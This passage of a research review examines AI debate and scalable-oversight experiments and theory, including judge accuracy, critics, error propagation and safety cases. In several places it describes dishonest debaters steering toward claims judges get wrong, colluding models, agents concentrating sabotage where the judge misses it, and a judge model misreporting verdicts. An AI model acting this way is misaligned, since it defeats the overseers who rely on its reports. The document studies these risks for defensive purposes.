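The paper's title contrasts people, who improved, with weaker models, which did not. But the five large models were right between 84.9 and 92.9 per cent of the time before the debate, so they had less room to improve, and all of them were much more accurate than the people after it. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what debate adds than of whether people or models make better judges.

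The smallest models tended to favour whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. In training, a debater could learn to exploit a preference this strong without improving its arguments. Showing each debate in both orders reveals the preference but doesn't make the judge better at assessing the arguments.

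Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a particular view of each technology, so that some judges would start with false beliefs. Half of the assigned views were false, so the large models' accuracy before the debate was close to 50 per cent. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o, from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. These results are hard to interpret, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

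Having models discuss a debate did not reliably help either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy as a group fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Accuracy fell most in groups where most of the copies had a true belief, from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from five models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The judges in these panels also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

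### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on a task closer to training. A model wrote an answer, and a weaker model labelled it correct or incorrect. In the debates, a critic first said whether it agreed with the answer. Unlike most debaters in earlier experiments, neither side had to defend a position it thought was false. Under consultancy, the model that wrote the answer defended it without a critic.

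The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. The judge could see the whole problem and the answer. Elasky and colleagues gave equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' explanations to see whether the judges had worked through the problem or only summarised what the other models said. The last two columns of the table show how often judges worked through the problem when their verdict was right.

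| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in score from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

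The gains for the first three pairs were significant, but the results for the other two were not. The range for the first pair comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking after it saw the critic's view. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when it had a critic.

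Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a better critic and a judge that checks. This is plausible, but three pairs met both conditions and two met neither, so the experiment can't show whether one condition would be enough. In the pairs that benefited, judges with a critic scored within three points of the critic's own score. They could have done this by copying the critic's opinion, although the reviewed explanations suggest they did more than that.

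Whether a judge checks a critic's claims or copies them would matter in training. Copying an honest critic gives good labels, but a critic rewarded for winning might learn to invent faults, which a judge that checks could still reject. Elasky and colleagues did not test this because they did not use the labels to train a model.

Critics mainly helped judges reject wrong answers. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. On programming problems, the critic could name an input for which the program gave the wrong output. The judge could then check a claim about one input, which is much closer to an atomic claim than "this program is correct".

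Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of debate made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a developer could save computation by using a single critique when labelling answers like these. Longer debates might still matter in training, or for claims that a critic can't refute with one example.

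### Leaving the decision to the debaters

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose asking less of the judge. Two models that disagree look for the premise or step that explains their disagreement (the *crux*), and each can adopt the other's answer. After at most five turns, the judge, a weaker model, reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

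The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after this kind of discussion. After a debate in which the models had to keep their original positions, judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. Discussion did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

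The improvement came mainly from the two models, which agreed on an answer in at least 96 per cent of cases. When they agreed, one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, by the researchers' count. It had to choose between two answers only 12 times. The experiment therefore shows that two models can often settle a disagreement better than a weak judge can, but it gives very little evidence about whether a judge can settle the crux.

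A judge could also have done well by finding out which model was better and always copying its answers. On average, the better model in each pair was right on 64.6 per cent of these questions, slightly more often than the judges were after a discussion. The judges did better than that model in one pair and worse in the other. With stronger judges, debate had a small advantage over discussion.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Recursive oversight can't rely on this assumption, because it is meant to work when a model may be trying to deceive the judge. Two models that share a false belief or have learned to cooperate could agree on a wrong answer, and a judge that accepts almost every agreement wouldn't notice. Identifying the crux could still help if the models then had to prove it to the judge instead of settling it between themselves.

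### From short debates to single claims

In nearly all of these experiments, the judge read a whole short debate and answered the original question. At the end of a recursive debate, the judge would instead see one claim from deep in the tree, with little of the surrounding argument. The closest test with people is still Ought's film-review experiment, in which each judge saw one step of an argument and the judges often disagreed.

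Single claims could be easier to judge than whole debates. In a 600-word debate about supersonic flight, the judge has to decide which of several claims matter. A recursive debate could narrow the dispute to whether Concorde carried passengers in 1976, and a judge with an encyclopedia would almost always get that right.

The claims that reach the judge could also be harder, because a dishonest debater will try to steer the debate towards claims the judge is likely to get wrong. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued for statements the researchers had assigned, so the results describe average cases and not the worst ones an opponent could find. A judge who is right about 95 per cent of ordinary claims may be right about far fewer of those a skilled opponent selects.

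The experiments support using evidence that judges can check for themselves wherever possible. Judges did well with genuine quotes from a hidden passage and with critics who could point to a specific error. They did much less well when two fluent arguments disagreed about facts that the judges could not look up. Rules that let the judge open a source, run a program or redo a calculation may therefore matter more than extra rounds of argument.

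Developers could test judges by giving them single claims from the bottom of real debates, including claims that a dishonest debater chose. They would need separate results for each kind of claim, because a judge who is excellent at checking records may be poor at assessing corrosion. To be 95 per cent sure that a judge is right about at least 99 per cent of claims of one kind, they would need the judge to decide about 300 claims with known answers and make no mistakes. They could assemble such a test for dates, calculations and some expert judgements, but not for whether preventing leaks is worth closing a street for six months.

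## How judging errors spread through a recursive scheme

Small chances of error add up, as in the earlier example with 1,000 studies. If a judge has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right about each of 1,000 claims, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting them all right is only about 37 per cent. The judges in the debate experiments were right far less often than 99.9 per cent of the time.

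Independent mistakes are easy to reduce by majority vote. If three judges who each err on one claim in 1,000 vote on every claim, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million, and all 1,000 verdicts are right 99.7 per cent of the time. Stable arguments also help, since they still hold when a few of their parts are wrong.

### Mistakes that judges share

Voting removes only the mistakes that differ from one judge to the next. If eleven people are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about once in 3,400 claims. But suppose all eleven falsely believe that old window panes are thicker at the bottom because glass slowly flows downwards. (The panes are uneven because of how they were made.) When a claim depends on this belief, all eleven vote for the wrong answer, so they are no better than one judge, and repeating the vote doesn't help.

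The same person can make both random errors, such as misreading a number, and systematic ones, such as those caused by the belief about glass. A reader of Irving's post on human error pointed out that some causes produce mostly random errors, while manipulation can produce very predictable ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. Replacing people with copies of one model doesn't solve this, because the copies have the same biases.

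A debater can exploit a judge's predictable errors. Suppose judges are wrong about 1 per cent of claims, and always the same ones. If a dishonest debater has 300 possible arguments for a false conclusion, each resting on a different claim, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one rests on a claim the judges get wrong.

The debater can exploit the judges' weakness without knowing about it in advance, because training rewards whichever arguments win. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly predicts that when AI agents do safety research, training pressure would concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

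### One path or the whole tree

In amplification, a mistake anywhere in the tree can affect the answer. If a tree has 10,000 atomic claims and each is judged with 99.9 per cent accuracy, only about one such tree in 22,000 would contain no mistakes. Training can remove some random errors, because a model that sees many examples can learn the usual answer. But if people consistently give the wrong answer, the model learns that answer.

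Recursive reward modeling depends on each helper's report. If a user scores a novel using four reports, and each is independently reliable 95 per cent of the time, all four are reliable 81 per cent of the time. The user's feedback also trained the helpers, so if the user always prefers plot summaries that sound confident, every later evaluation that relies on the plot helper will reflect this preference.

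Debate seems much safer when errors are random, because the judge decides only one atomic claim. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the judge gets that claim wrong once in 1,000 debates, however large the tree is. When errors are systematic, the size of the tree matters again, because a mistake about any claim in it could decide the debate. Suppose Alice's argument depends on all of 10,000 true claims, and the judge would always reject ten of them. If Bob knows which ten, he can take every debate to one of them and win.

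Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to speed up one very large computation that explores every branch. Systematic human error can make even the full computation unsafe, though a better protocol may compensate for some kinds of error.

One option is to stop Bob from choosing the path. Li and colleagues' protocol already has him pick subclaims at random, and a program could do this for him. But the judge would then have to decide many runs of the debate, about 190 in the earlier example, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie.

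If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in 1,000, an honest Alice has a 17 per cent chance of losing at least one of those runs. Forgiving one loss reduces her risk of failing to under 2 per cent, but it raises a liar's chance of escaping from 5 to about 20 per cent, even if the judge recognises every lie. More runs would improve this trade-off for random errors but would not help with a lie that the judge always believes.

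### Learning from corrupted verdicts

The calculations so far treat the debaters as already trained. Lechner and colleagues study what wrong verdicts do to debaters who are still learning. In their model, each round has four steps:

1. The debaters receive a yes-or-no question.
2. One debater, the Proposer, gives an answer.
3. The Proposer and the other debater, the Responder, exchange arguments.
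4. The judge gives a verdict based on the question and the arguments.

Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. They know what kinds of judge are possible, but not which arguments will lead the judge to that answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each guess. If k of those answers are corrupted, good methods make about k mistakes, plus a number that grows more slowly than k. Over time, the learner's error rate therefore approaches the rate of corrupted answers. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning through debate has no such general guarantee, even when the two debaters cooperate.

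Their proof uses a simple set of judges. Suppose the debaters face the same question in every round and have 40 possible arguments. If the true answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one argument makes the judge say yes, and the debaters have to find it. They can try two arguments per round, so they need 20 rounds. If they alternate between guessing yes and no while they search, they make ten mistakes.

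Now suppose up to five verdicts may be wrong. A single "no" is then not enough to rule out an argument, because it could be wrong. The debaters have to see each argument fail six times, which takes 120 rounds and causes up to 60 mistakes.

More generally, with 4d arguments and k corrupted verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k × d, whatever strategy the debaters use. Since d has no upper limit, a tiny share of corrupted verdicts can cause many mistakes. With 400 arguments, five corrupted verdicts are only 0.4 per cent of the 1,200 rounds the debaters need, yet debaters who alternate their guesses are wrong about half the time.

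An adversary chose the bad verdicts in this example, but random ones can also do disproportionate harm. In another of Lechner and colleagues' examples, each question has four possible pairs of arguments, one of which misleads the judge. If the debaters argue at random, the judge is right 75 per cent of the time, and the debaters can soon learn which answer the judge gives more often. If a random third of the verdicts are then replaced with the wrong answer, the judge is right 50 per cent of the time. The verdicts now contain no information, so the debaters are wrong in half the rounds although only a third of the verdicts were corrupted.

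A method from Lechner and colleagues limits the damage to at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average, where d is the number of mistakes that the best fixed strategy could be forced to make with a reliable judge. It runs 4k copies of a learner and answers by majority vote. One randomly chosen copy picks the arguments and learns from the verdict, so each bad verdict misleads only one copy.

These worst-case results about artificial judges don't show how much judging errors would affect real debate training. A language model begins training with a lot of information about which arguments people find convincing, so it wouldn't have to try 400 blindly. But the underlying difficulty is realistic. When a judge rejects an answer, the debaters can't tell whether the answer was false, the argument was poor or the judge made a mistake.

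### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Lechner and colleagues also question whether the debaters should be trained as opponents. If each debater aims only to limit its worst-case losses, the Responder has no reason to try. A Proposer with a correct answer and a perfect argument could beat it in every round, so all the Responder's strategies have the same worst case, including one that lets false answers stand. In one example, the Proposer starts with a wrong answer and a weak argument a quarter of the time, and a Responder using that strategy never gives it a reason to change the answer or the argument.

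They suggest that debaters instead minimise *regret*, which here counts only the losses a debater could have avoided. In the same example, the Proposer then makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long training lasts.

Minimising worst-case regret doesn't always work either. Suppose there are two kinds of question:

- On the first kind, the judge's verdict reveals the correct answer whatever the debaters argue.
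- On the second kind, the correct answer is always no, but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments will convince the judge.

If every round brings a new question of the second kind, the Proposer can't expect to win more than half the rounds. A Proposer that always answers questions of the first kind by tossing a coin has the same worst case, so it counts as optimal. But if the first kind comes up in every round, this Proposer gives the wrong answer half the time. Cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake, because they would learn the answer from the first verdict.

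Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where opposed debaters can't learn but cooperating ones can. The example shows only that opposed debaters can keep making mistakes here, not that they have to, because a Proposer that remembered the first verdict would also be optimal by this measure.

Cooperating debaters by definition share the goal of finding the truth. A developer who could rely on two models to share that goal would need debate much less. Cooperation might speed up learning when the developer can check the answers independently, but it would remove the opponent that is supposed to expose lies.

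### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a debate rule for judges who are sometimes systematically wrong. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose in advance a set of questions, up to a share ε of the total, and replace the judge's answers to them with anything he likes.

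If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would hold despite any errors of that size. In the earlier dispute about water mains, Bob might choose every question about what corrosion looks like in a photograph. Alice would then need other evidence, such as the record of leaks.

But Bob could choose the questions about leaks too. All the questions about one town's pipes make up a tiny share of the questions people answer, so even an ε of 1 per cent would let him replace every answer Alice needs. Wei Dai raised this problem in a comment on the post, using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops.

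Measuring ε against the questions that reach the judge in real debates would avoid this. If 20 per cent of those questions were about the town's pipes, an ε of 1 per cent would no longer let Bob replace all the answers about them. But debaters may steer towards strange questions that people often get wrong, so accuracy on everyday questions wouldn't show that ε is small enough. Irving notes that developers can at least observe which questions reach the judge, because trained debaters produce them. Developers must still assume that people answer those questions correctly.

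Bob's set would also be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether each question is in the set. The judge can test the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't put too many in the set. However, the copy has to decide in advance how to treat every question that might come up, which could be very hard.

Wei Dai also asked how to measure ε when many questions have no known correct answers. Irving offered two partial solutions. Developers could compare ordinary judgements with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time. They could also raise ε until it starts to prevent useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε according to how much caution still allows useful work, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

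### Tolerating a small share of errors

In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues accept that an AI system trained through debate will sometimes be wrong, and try to ensure that a few errors can't do much harm. The case concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

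Buhl and colleagues call a setting *low-stakes* if the damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, is small compared with everything at stake. They argue that sabotaging a research paper would take many bad actions. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and 0.1 per cent are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average. If sabotage requires 50 and the errors are independent, sabotage will almost never happen.

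The agent's errors might not be independent, though. An agent that behaved well in 999 sessions and badly throughout the thousandth could have the same average error rate as one that spread its errors evenly. Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if it did the worst possible harm, and they continue debate training while the agent is in use. This training discourages bad actions that the judge recognises, but an agent could concentrate its sabotage in bad actions that the judge misses. The error limit therefore has to hold within each session as well as on average.

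The safety case assumes that people's systematic errors in judging stay below some limit, and that the errors of the model that imitates their verdicts during training do too. Buhl and colleagues set no limit for random errors because they expect these to cancel out in training. They exclude questions that involve value judgements and suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased.

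Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the limits need to be. Trial debates could measure people's errors in mathematics, where the answers are known, but the results might not apply elsewhere. The model that imitates people could also misrepresent their verdicts on purpose, perhaps to help the agent it is judging. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure, and say the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

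It also applies only where a single mistake does little harm. If one action could cause a disaster, a low error rate is not enough, and training afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

### Accepting a claim only after enough checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, account for the judge's mistakes in the rule for accepting a claim. A person makes a series of small checks on an answer from one AI system, which has no opponent. The person rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check adds to a score, and the person accepts the claim when the score is high enough.

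Suppose an AI system says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, and checks one at random. If the schedule has a conflict, the organiser has at least a 1 per cent chance of checking a requirement it breaks. If the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, the chance of noticing the conflict is at least 0.9 per cent, so a bad schedule has at most a 99.1 per cent chance of passing.

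The score starts at 1, and each pass divides it by 0.991. To limit the chance of ever accepting a bad schedule to 5 per cent, the organiser waits until the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20, which takes 332 passes. This limit holds however the AI system adapts its answers, even if the organiser's mistakes aren't independent.

The guarantee for good schedules is much weaker, because every check is another chance to reject one by mistake. The guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is 0.9^332, which is practically zero. To raise it to 90 per cent, the organiser would have to carry out about 99.96 per cent of checks correctly. Checking all 100 requirements once would also be quicker than making 332 checks.

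Random checks are more useful when each one is likely to expose a mistake. To test whether one matrix (a grid of numbers) is the product of two others, you can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the claimed product is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such tests with multiplying the matrices directly, allowing the reviewer the same total effort for each method. They aim to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones.

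| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets. The figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is, and full multiplication would also meet both targets if it were less tiring.

The protocol's main assumption about the judge is that they have a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly, whatever the AI system has said. This is very demanding, because an average success rate is not enough. If the judge always misunderstands one requirement, the minimum for that check is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The protocol also needs claims that are definitely true or false, which rules out many value judgements.

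Zhang and colleagues have not tested the protocol on people. They had one language model question another and then accept or reject its answer, but the experiments left out the protocol's prescribed checks and score. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of the correct answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed and 15 per cent of the incorrect ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are harder, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the incorrect ones.
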